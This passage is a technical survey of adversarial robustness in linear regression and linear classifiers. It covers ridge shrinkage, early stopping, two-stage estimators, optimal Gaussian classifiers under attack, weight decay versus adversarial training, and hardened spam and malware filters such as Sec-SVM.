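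| n | Weak features | Interpolator, no attack | Interpolator, attack | Ridge, no attack | Ridge, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁴ | 0.020 | 1.3 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 0.0020 | 10 | 0.0019 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ | 0.0002 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.023 |

Each tenfold increase in data makes the interpolator about ten times more accurate on unaltered inputs but about ten times worse under attack. Always predicting zero has a risk of only 1. The interpolator's growing error under attack would not show up in a test on unaltered data.

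The formula nσ²/T also reconciles this result with Ribeiro and Schön's. When p uncorrelated features all have variance one, T is about p, so the noise part of the coefficients has a squared length of about nσ²/p, which approaches zero as p grows. In Hao and Zhang's setting, T grows too slowly for the noise part to vanish. Ribeiro and Schön also keep n fixed as they add features, whereas Hao and Zhang let n grow.

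Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the attack is relative to the input. With unit-variance features, a fixed budget becomes negligible relative to a typical input as p grows. If the features are divided by √p to keep the input's length fixed, T becomes 1 and the squared length of the interpolator approaches n(‖β*‖₂² + σ²). Ribeiro and Schön also derive this formula, and note that under this scaling the interpolator's ℓ2 robustness gets worse with more training data. Similarly, the adversarial error in Hao and Zhang's result would no longer grow without bound if the budget shrank faster than √(T/(nσ²)).

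### Can a ridge penalty fix it?

Ridge regression solves the problem in the table, but Hao and Zhang's second theorem describes cases where it has a price. Under further conditions, they prove that for every ridge penalty λ the sum

(excess standard risk of ridge)/(‖β*‖₂² × excess standard risk of the interpolator) + (adversarial risk of ridge)/δ²

grows without limit. The conditions require the variances and the true coefficients to fall slowly from one direction to the next, and the noise not to drown the signal. A penalty strong enough to remove the noise from the tail then also removes signal from directions that the interpolator captures well. The example in the table fails these conditions because all its signal lies in one direction.

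Hao and Zhang summarise the theorem as showing that no single penalty can make both risks small. This overstates what they prove, because the first term compares ridge with the interpolator, whose excess risk tends to zero. Ridge can have many times the interpolator's excess risk and still be very accurate.

One of their examples illustrates this. The variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with a sum of about n^(3/4), and the true coefficients have a finite total length. With λ = 1/log n, the squared length of the noise part is at most about σ²n^(3/4)/(nλ²), which tends to zero. The excess standard risk also tends to zero, because λ does, and the adversarial risk stays close to that of the true coefficients. The drawback is that the standard risk falls much more slowly than the interpolator's.

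Hao and Zhang acknowledge that an estimator that keeps only the main directions can do well on both risks if the variances or the coefficients fall quickly, but say that an analyst rarely knows how many directions to keep.

Overfitting can also remain harmless under attack if training accounts for the attack. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy training data and still come close to the best possible standard and adversarial risks if the attacks are moderate. Hao and Zhang regard this as consistent with their theorem because the noise in the 2021 result is low.

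### Shrinkage helps even without noise

If the labels have no noise, the interpolator is a projection of β*, so its norm can't exceed that of β*. This bounds its adversarial risk, and Hao and Zhang therefore call it robust. A positive ridge penalty can still lower that risk. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), Donhauser and colleagues prove this for linear regression with uncorrelated Gaussian features of equal variance. They prove a similar result for adversarially trained logistic regression.

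The earlier argument about label noise explains why. With fewer examples than features, the training data determine only part of β*. The rest still affects new labels, but the model can't predict that effect, so it acts like label noise. When labels are noisy, some shrinkage reduces the worst-case error under any attack.

With p = 2n, for instance, the data reveal about half of the signal's variance, and the hidden half acts as noise of equal size. This is the earlier example with ‖β*‖₂ = σ, scaled down by half. For δ = 0.5 and ‖β*‖₂ = 1, the best common factor is again 0.52, which lowers the adversarial risk from 1.02 to 0.88.

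With unlimited noise-free data, the true coefficients β* are best for any δ below 0.80. No shrinkage is needed in this range once there are as many noise-free examples as features, because least squares then recovers β* exactly. An analyst with fewer examples should shrink the coefficients even if the labels are noise-free.

### Stopping gradient descent early

Stopping gradient descent early can also shrink the coefficients, without an added penalty. When there are more features than examples, gradient descent on the training error, started from zero, converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. It fits high-variance directions first, so stopping early leaves out most of the noise that the interpolator fits in the low-variance directions.

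In the benign-overfitting example with 1,000 examples, the training inputs have variance of about 1 in the signal direction and 0.001 in each of the directions that absorb noise. At time t = 10, gradient descent has learned nearly all of the signal but only 1% of each noise coefficient. The squared length of the coefficients is about 1.1 instead of 1,000, and the risk under attack is about 0.017 instead of 10.

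This works because the attack is an ℓ2 attack, for which the best stopping time comes within a factor of 1.69 of the optimum when the distribution is known. *Robust Linear Regression* also shows how early stopping fails when the adversary can change some features much more than others. Take two uncorrelated features of variance one, true coefficients (1/√m, 1), and an attack limited by

Δx₁²/m + mΔx₂² ≤ δ².

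For m = 100 and δ = 1, the adversary can move the first feature by up to 10 but the second by only 0.1. The first feature contributes only 1% of the signal's variance, so dropping it is the obvious defence and gives an adversarial risk of 0.036 without label noise. Gradient descent can't drop only the first feature, because both features have the same variance and it therefore learns their coefficients at the same rate. Every stopping time gives a scaled copy of β*, and the best one has a risk of 0.91. As m grows, the optimal risk tends to zero, but the best risk along the gradient descent path does not.

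To fix this, Scetbon and Dohmatob transform the data before running gradient descent, a method they call GD+. In the example, the analyst multiplies the first feature by 0.1 and the second by 10, so that the adversary can change both by the same amount. The variances become 0.01 and 100, and gradient descent now learns the second coefficient 10,000 times as fast as the first. Stopping at the right time again gives an error within a factor of 1.69 of the optimum, and this holds for any weighted ℓ2 attack if the transformation matches the weights.

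Other attack norms are harder. If the features are uncorrelated, some transformation and stopping time always give an error within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but the right transformation depends on β*. A simple choice is to rescale the data so that every direction has the same variance, which amounts to multiplying β* by a common factor. Scetbon and Dohmatob show that this suffices against ℓ∞ attacks when the true coefficients have similar sizes and Σ is well conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest variances are not too different. This rescaling can fail badly when a few coefficients dominate, as in the earlier example with coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

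### Estimate first, then shrink

Scetbon and Dohmatob therefore propose a two-stage estimator that avoids the search for a transformation. The first stage estimates β* and Σ by any suitable method, without considering the attack. The second stage uses these estimates, β̂₀ and Σ̂, and finds the coefficients that minimise

(√((β − β̂₀)ᵀΣ̂(β − β̂₀)) + δ‖β‖)²,

where ‖β‖ is the dual norm for the attack. This is the approximation to the adversarial risk that is at most 1.1124 times too large. With perfect estimates, the result is therefore within that factor of the optimum for any attack norm.

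Limited data adds an error that depends on the accuracy of the first stage. Scetbon and Dohmatob bound this error by a multiple of ‖β̂₀ − β*‖₂² + ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖², where the second norm is the largest error of Σ̂ in any direction. The guarantee assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, that the attack norm and budget are known, and that errors are measured against the noise-free signal.

The squares can understate the harm from estimation error when attacks are weak. With a single feature of variance one, β* is the best coefficient for small δ, and a small estimation error h raises the exact risk by roughly 2cδ|h|, proportional to |h| rather than h². The factor of 1.1124 allows for very small errors of this kind, but an analyst who wants the exact optimum needs a more accurate first stage than the squares suggest.

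For the second stage, Scetbon and Dohmatob give a general algorithm and a simpler one for ℓ∞ attacks on uncorrelated features. The simpler one soft-thresholds the estimated coefficients, using the adversarial risk on held-out data to choose the threshold. They tested both algorithms on simulated data with 200 features, ten of which had nonzero coefficients. The adversarial risk fell as the sample grew.

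Xing and colleagues had introduced the two-stage idea for ℓ2 attacks. They estimate β* and Σ, insert the estimates into the equation for the best λ, and compute

β̂ = (Σ̂ + λ̂I)⁻¹Σ̂β̂₀.

They separate the stages because adversarial training on the data does not use what the analyst may know about β*. When p is much larger than n, the adversarial risk on the training data may also be a poor guide to the risk on new data. With two stages, the analyst can use a lasso to estimate a sparse β*, one with few nonzero coefficients, and still protect the final model against an ℓ2 attack. If the features are correlated, the ridge step spreads weight over them, so the final coefficients are generally not sparse.

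Xing and colleagues also prove lower bounds that no estimator can beat. Let β_δ be the best coefficients under attack, and suppose that ‖β*‖₂ is at most L. Without sparsity, and with p well below n, the expected squared distance between an estimate and β_δ is, in the worst case and up to a constant, at least

(p/n) × max(σ², L²).

If at most k of the true coefficients are nonzero, and the covariances between features fall off with their distance in some natural order, the bound becomes the larger of

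σ²k(1 + log(p/k))/n and L²n^(−2a/(2a+1)),

where a larger a means that the covariances fall off faster. For 1,000 examples, 10,000 features, ten nonzero coefficients and σ = L = a = 1, these two terms are about 0.08 and 0.01. The ratio p/n is 10, so without sparsity there would be little hope of finding β_δ. The two-stage estimator attains the best possible rate in both the low-dimensional and the sparse case.

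The terms with L remain even when the labels have no noise. In ordinary regression, enough noise-free examples determine β* exactly, and the error is zero. Under an attack strong enough that shrinkage reduces the error, the best coefficients also depend on Σ, which the analyst must estimate from a finite sample. Estimating Σ requires no labels, so extra unlabelled inputs can make the model more robust even when labels are expensive.

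## Classifiers: why the direction of the coefficients matters more than their size

Shrinking a regression model's coefficients can reduce its accuracy, because its predictions have to match the size of the label as well as its sign. A linear classifier only has to choose between two categories, and the overall size of its coefficients doesn't affect which one it chooses.

### Shrinking every coefficient changes no decision

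The two categories have the labels y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes the score xᵀβ + b, where b is the intercept, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Halving both β and b halves every score but doesn't change its sign, so every prediction stays the same. This is also true for attacked inputs x + Δx, so the error rates with and without an attack are both unchanged.

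The margin y(xᵀβ + b) is positive when the classifier is right. An attack can lower it by at most δ‖β‖, where ‖β‖ is again the dual norm, so an input is safe from every permitted attack when

y(xᵀβ + b) > δ‖β‖.

Suppose β = (3, 4), b = 0, and an input of class +1 has a score of 0.4. An ℓ2 adversary with δ = 0.1 can lower the score by 0.5, which is enough to change the decision. Halving each coefficient reduces the score to 0.2 and the amount the adversary can lower it to 0.25, so the adversary can still change the decision. In both cases, the smallest attack that reaches the decision boundary has size 0.08. In general, this size is |xᵀβ + b|/‖β‖, the distance from the input to the boundary in the attack's norm.

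The size of the coefficients matters if someone uses the score itself, for example by converting it to a probability. It also matters if the analyst shrinks the coefficients but not the intercept, because this moves the decision boundary.

### The attacked error rate for two Gaussian classes

Suppose the two classes are equally common and have means μ and −μ. Around its class mean, each feature varies independently with a Gaussian distribution of variance one. By symmetry we can set b = 0. The margin is then Gaussian with mean μᵀβ and standard deviation ‖β‖₂, and the attack subtracts δ‖β‖ from it. The attacked error rate is therefore

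Q( (μᵀβ − δ‖β‖) / ‖β‖₂ ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The numerator is the average margin that remains after the attack, and the denominator is the spread of the scores within a class. Multiplying β by a positive constant multiplies both and leaves the error rate unchanged.

For an ℓ2 attack, the expression becomes Q(‖μ‖₂cos θ − δ), where θ is the angle between β and μ. It is smallest at θ = 0 for every δ, so β = μ is the best choice with or without an attack. This choice gives Fisher's linear discriminant, the standard classifier for this problem. Its error rate under attack is Q(‖μ‖₂ − δ), which reaches 50% at δ = ‖μ‖₂. In regression with noisy labels, by contrast, even a weak ℓ2 attack changes the best coefficients.

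For an ℓ∞ attack, if all the means are positive, no coefficient should be negative, and the numerator is the sum of (μᵢ − δ)βᵢ. A feature with μᵢ below δ can only lower this sum, so its coefficient should be zero. For the other features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives βᵢ = μᵢ − δ. The best coefficients are therefore the soft-thresholded means. The amount subtracted is δ, whereas in regression it depends on the noise and the other coefficients.

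With μ = (2, 0.3) and δ = 0.5, the adversary can shift the second feature by 0.5, although its class mean is only 0.3 from zero. After this shift, the feature points to the wrong class on average. The first case in the table shows the effect of dropping this feature. In the second case, one feature has mean 2, another 100 have mean 0.2 each, and δ is 0.3.

| Case | Coefficients | Error, no attack | Error, ℓ∞ attack |
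|---|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | Class means | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| One weak feature | Soft-thresholded | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 100 weak features | Class means | 0.23% | 31% |
| 100 weak features | Soft-thresholded | 2.3% | 4.5% |

Dropping one weak feature makes little difference, but dropping 100 of them reduces the attacked error from 31% to 4.5%. It also increases the error on unaltered inputs tenfold, because the weak features account for half of ‖μ‖₂². Multiplying all the coefficients by a common factor would leave the attacked error at 31%.

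In some problems no choice of coefficients helps. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, compare two problems with ‖μ‖₂ = 6, for which the best error on unaltered inputs is about one in a billion. In the first problem, all p features have mean 6/√p. In the second, one feature has mean 6 and the rest have mean zero. An ℓ∞ attack with δ = 6/√p, or 0.06 for 10,000 features, erases the difference between the classes in the first problem and raises the best error to 50%. In the second problem, the best error under the same attack is slightly more than one in a billion.

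### Why no other classifier does better

For these two classes, no nonlinear classifier can do better than the best linear one. An adversary can subtract the same vector z from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. The attacked inputs then form two Gaussian classes with means μ − z and −(μ − z), and no classifier can tell these apart with an error below Q(‖μ − z‖₂). The adversary's best choice is the permitted z closest to μ. For an ℓ∞ attack with positive means, zᵢ is the smaller of μᵢ and δ, so μ − z is the vector of soft-thresholded means. With this best z, the linear classifier with β = μ − z has an error of exactly Q(‖μ − z‖₂) under its own worst attack, so no classifier can beat it.

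Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved this for equally common classes with any shared covariance Σ, and for every attack norm. (One formula in their proof has a reversed sign, which doesn't affect the result.) Dan and colleagues restated it in a simpler form. The best coefficients are

β = Σ⁻¹(μ − z),

where z is the permitted change that makes (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) as small as possible.

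For an ℓ2 attack weaker than ‖μ‖₂, solving for z gives β = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, the same form as ridge regression. The penalty λ is zero without an attack and grows without limit as δ approaches ‖μ‖₂. If the variances are equal, λ changes only the length of β, which has no effect on decisions, but if they are unequal, it also changes the direction. The table shows an example with two uncorrelated features that have variances of 1 and 0.01 and means of 1 and 0.1, and an ℓ2 attack with δ = 0.2. Each β is scaled so that its first coefficient is 1.

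| Penalty λ | Coefficients | Error, no attack | Error, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 10) | 7.9% | 50% |
| 0.21 (best under attack) | (1, 0.54) | 14.6% | 20.5% |
| Infinite | (1, 0.1) | 15.6% | 20.9% |

Without an attack, the two features are equally informative, because each one's mean equals its standard deviation. As in regression, ridge protects against attacks by shrinking the coefficient of the low-variance feature most.

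Bhagoji and colleagues point out that the trade-off disappears if the budget has the same shape as the noise, so that the adversary can move an input furthest in the directions where the features vary most. The same classifier is then best whatever the size of the budget. This happens, for example, with an ℓ2 attack on features of equal variance.

There is rarely a formula for the lowest possible error under attack on real data, but Bhagoji and colleagues show how to bound it. If two inputs from different classes are at most 2δ apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, and no classifier can get both right. Matching up such pairs gives a lower bound on any classifier's error under attack on those inputs. They applied this to 2,000 images of handwritten 3s and 2,000 of 7s. A neural network trained against ℓ2 attacks made more errors than the bound, and the gap widened as δ grew.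 An analyst can use the same bound to check whether a linear classifier's errors are avoidable.

### Learning the direction from data

In practice the analyst has to estimate μ and Σ. Dan and colleagues insert the estimates into the formula for β. They prove that with p features and n examples, the attacked error then exceeds the best possible by at most a multiple of

r·exp(−r²/8)·p/n,

where r is twice the separation √((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)) that remains after the attack. No other method can do much better. The attack thus makes the classifier harder to learn as well as less accurate, because it reduces r.

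### When one class is more common

If one class is more common than the other, even an ℓ2 attack changes the best classifier. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that for features with variance one and an ℓ2 attack weaker than ‖μ‖₂, the best classifier predicts +1 when

(1 − δ/‖μ‖₂)xᵀμ > ½ ln(share of class −1 / share of class +1).

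The right side is the usual threshold for unequal classes. On the left, the coefficients μ shrink by a common factor. This changes decisions only because the threshold stays fixed, so an input needs stronger evidence before the classifier assigns it to the rarer class.

In one of their examples, ‖μ‖₂ = 1, δ = 0.5 and 20% of inputs are in class +1, so the formula halves the coefficients. Halving them lowers the error under attack from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises the error on unaltered inputs from 11.2% to 13.7%. Always predicting −1 would be wrong 20% of the time, so under attack the ordinary classifier is slightly worse than ignoring the input, and the best one is only slightly better.

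Dobriban and colleagues prove that no classifier, including a neural network, achieves the lowest error both with and without an attack when the classes are unequal. For ℓ∞ attacks, they show that soft-thresholded means with the usual threshold are best among linear classifiers.

They also study three Gaussian classes in a line. The region that a classifier assigns to the middle class is useless if it is narrower than 2δ, because the adversary can push every input out of it. If the middle class is rare enough, the best classifier never predicts it. A small change in the class shares can therefore make the width of the best region jump from zero to more than 2δ.

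### Why size matters again during training

Training software rarely minimises the error rate directly, because a small change in β usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. It minimises a smoother loss that falls as the margin m grows. Logistic regression uses log(1 + exp(−m)), and a support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). Both depend on the value of m, so doubling β changes the loss without changing any decision.

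*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) explains how a penalty on the size of β can also change its direction. When the coefficients are large, both losses are close to zero for correctly classified examples, so the misclassified ones dominate training and the boundary tilts to accommodate them. When a strong penalty keeps the coefficients small, both losses are nearly straight lines over the range of the margins, so every example has equal influence on training. Training then maximises the average distance between the examples and the boundary, and β points from one class average to the other.

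In the Gaussian example with unequal variances, these are the coefficients for an infinite λ. Their error under attack was within half a percentage point of the lowest, while the coefficients that were most accurate on unaltered inputs did no better under attack than random guessing. A penalty on the size of β can therefore protect a classifier, but only by changing the direction of the β that training finds.

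Tanay and Griffin tested this on every pair of handwritten digits, with 3,000 training images per class and 81 penalties between 0.1 and 10 million. Weak penalties gave the lowest training error, and strong ones gave the largest average distance from the boundary. The error on new, unaltered images was lowest at intermediate penalties. When the classes are balanced, the average distance doesn't depend on the intercept, so the SVMs with the strongest penalties had badly placed intercepts and misclassified many unaltered images.

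Tanay and Griffin also dispute the explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues that linear models are vulnerable because many small changes add up in high dimensions. They attribute the vulnerability to the tilt of the boundary instead. For ℓ2 attacks, the Gaussian formula supports their explanation, since ‖μ‖₂cos θ − δ depends on the angle but not on the number of features. For ℓ∞ attacks, the number of features matters too, because changing each of p features by up to δ allows a total change of ℓ2 length up to δ√p.

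### A penalty inside the loss or outside it

Adversarial training replaces each margin m with m − δ‖β‖. For logistic regression and an ℓ∞ attack, it minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(δ‖β‖₁ − m)).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this objective in 2014. (Their printed version also multiplies δ‖β‖₁ by the label, which is correct only for class +1.) They compared it with ℓ1 weight decay, which adds λ‖β‖₁ to the ordinary loss. In adversarial training the penalty is inside the logarithm, so its effect depends on the margin. If δ‖β‖₁ = 1, the penalty raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.31 for an example on the boundary (m = 0), but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for an example with m = 5. Weight decay adds the same amount however well the model classifies the examples, so Goodfellow and colleagues considered it more pessimistic.

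"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared adversarial training with ℓ1 weight decay on maxout networks, a type of neural network, using handwritten digits. Adversarial training worked well with δ = 0.25. Weight decay on the first layer with λ = 0.0025 was too strong and left the training error above 5%, while smaller values of λ didn't improve accuracy on new images. These results provide little evidence about linear models. The values of δ and λ also aren't comparable, because δ is a change in pixel brightness and λ is a penalty per unit of coefficient size.

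For the Gaussian classes with equal variances, adversarial training with unlimited data finds the direction of β that minimises the error rate under attack, whatever length the loss favours. If we hold ‖β‖₂ fixed, the spread of the margins is fixed too, so this error rate and any loss that falls with the margin are both lowest when μᵀβ − δ‖β‖ is highest. Dobriban and colleagues prove this for classifiers without an intercept and any strictly decreasing loss.

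In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) repeated Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on a logistic regression that distinguishes 3s from 7s, again with δ = 0.25, but trained the model with strong weight decay.

| Training | Error, no attack | Error, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 weight decay | about 4% | 64% |
| ℓ2 weight decay, starting from the difference between the average digits | 4% | 59% |
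| ℓ1 weight decay | about 4% | 43% |

The model with the ℓ1 penalty had a lower error under the ℓ∞ attack than the models with ℓ2 weight decay at about the same ordinary error, as we would expect. But it did only slightly better than always giving the same answer, which would be wrong about half the time because the two digits are about equally common. Both ℓ2 models did worse than that. Raising the ℓ1 penalty from 3.25 to 32 lowered the error under attack to 25%.

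Galloway and colleagues nevertheless prefer the ℓ2 penalty. They warn that tuning a model against one attack at one strength gives little indication of how it will perform against others. They describe adversarial training as shifting the data relative to the loss, and weight decay as rescaling the loss. They argue that weight decay is the more reliable defence because it remains stable over a wider range of conditions.

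### Support vector machines and a shared budget

The usual penalty, added outside the loss, also corresponds to an adversary with a different budget. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) showed in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that certain robust SVMs are equivalent to SVMs with a norm penalty.

Suppose the adversary has a total budget C to divide among all the training examples. Moving one example by a distance d raises its hinge loss by at most d‖β‖, so the total loss rises by at most C‖β‖. The adversary achieves this by spending the whole budget on an example with a margin below 1. If no linear classifier separates the training classes, such an example always exists. The worst-case total loss is then exactly

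(sum of the hinge losses) + C‖β‖.

A separate budget for each example puts the penalty back inside the loss. Take three examples with margins of 2.5, 0.8 and −0.3, so that their hinge losses are 0, 0.2 and 1.3, and let C‖β‖ = 1. With a shared budget, the adversary raises the total loss from 1.5 to 2.5. If the adversary has to divide the budget equally among the examples, the total rises only to 2.17, because the first example's margin stays above 1 and its third of the budget has no effect.

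A standard SVM penalises ‖β‖₂² instead of ‖β‖₂. As the penalty weight varies, both versions give the same set of classifiers, so the standard SVM also protects against changes to the training data that share an ℓ2 budget.

### Spam and malware filters

Penalising the largest coefficient, the defence that matches an ℓ1 attack, helps when attackers can change only a few features. Many spam and malware filters use binary features, such as whether a message contains a certain word or an app requests a certain permission. Each word or permission that the attacker adds or removes changes one feature by 1. With k changes, the attacker can lower the score by at most the sum of the k largest absolute coefficients, which never exceeds k‖β‖∞.

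Suppose a malicious app has a score of 3 and the filter flags positive scores. If the two features most typical of harmless apps have coefficients of −2 and −1.5, adding both is enough to evade the filter. If no coefficient exceeds 0.25 in absolute value, the attacker has to change at least 12 features. The cap helps only because the app's score stays at 3. Dividing all the coefficients and the intercept by 8 would also meet the cap, but it would lower the score to 0.375, and adding the same two features would still be enough.

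Demontis, Biggio and colleagues tested this idea on Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). Their alternative, Sec-SVM, minimises the usual SVM objective but keeps every coefficient between a lower and an upper limit. The limits spread the weight more evenly across features, so an attacker has to manipulate more of them (*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, 2020).

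When the attacker knew the classifier exactly, Drebin's detection rate fell to 60% after changes to two features, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after 15 changes. The paper calls this about a tenfold improvement, though 15 is 7.5 times two. Without an attack, a combination of several SVMs had the highest detection rate, above 96% with 1% of harmless apps wrongly flagged, followed by the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM.

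The number of changes is a better measure of protection here than a single detection rate, but it doesn't measure how hard those changes are to make. An attacker may easily add 15 unused permissions or function calls to an app but be unable to remove one that the malware needs. Some ways of disguising malware also leave important features intact. Drebin still detected most malware whose code had been scrambled with DexGuard, a commercial tool, because DexGuard doesn't alter the features taken from the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components.

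An ℓ1 penalty produces a sparse filter, which takes less computation to run but which an attacker can evade by changing fewer features. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), also by Demontis, Biggio and colleagues, examines this trade-off for linear classifiers of the kind used against spam and malware. It proposes an "octagonal" penalty that combines the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, so that the analyst can choose how much sparsity to give up for security.

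*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) disputes that this conflict is general. It considers attackers who can add features but not remove them, as when a spammer appends harmless words to a message that still has to contain the advertisement. Only negative coefficients help such an attacker, since adding a feature with a positive coefficient raises the spam score. In tests, appending seven words to each message in a 2006 email set and four in a 2007 set evaded an ordinary linear filter every time.

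Requiring all the coefficients to be zero or positive stopped these attacks completely. It also made the filters sparser, because every word typical of legitimate mail received a coefficient of zero. The filters became less accurate on unaltered messages, and a spammer could still evade them by removing or rewriting the words that indicate spam.
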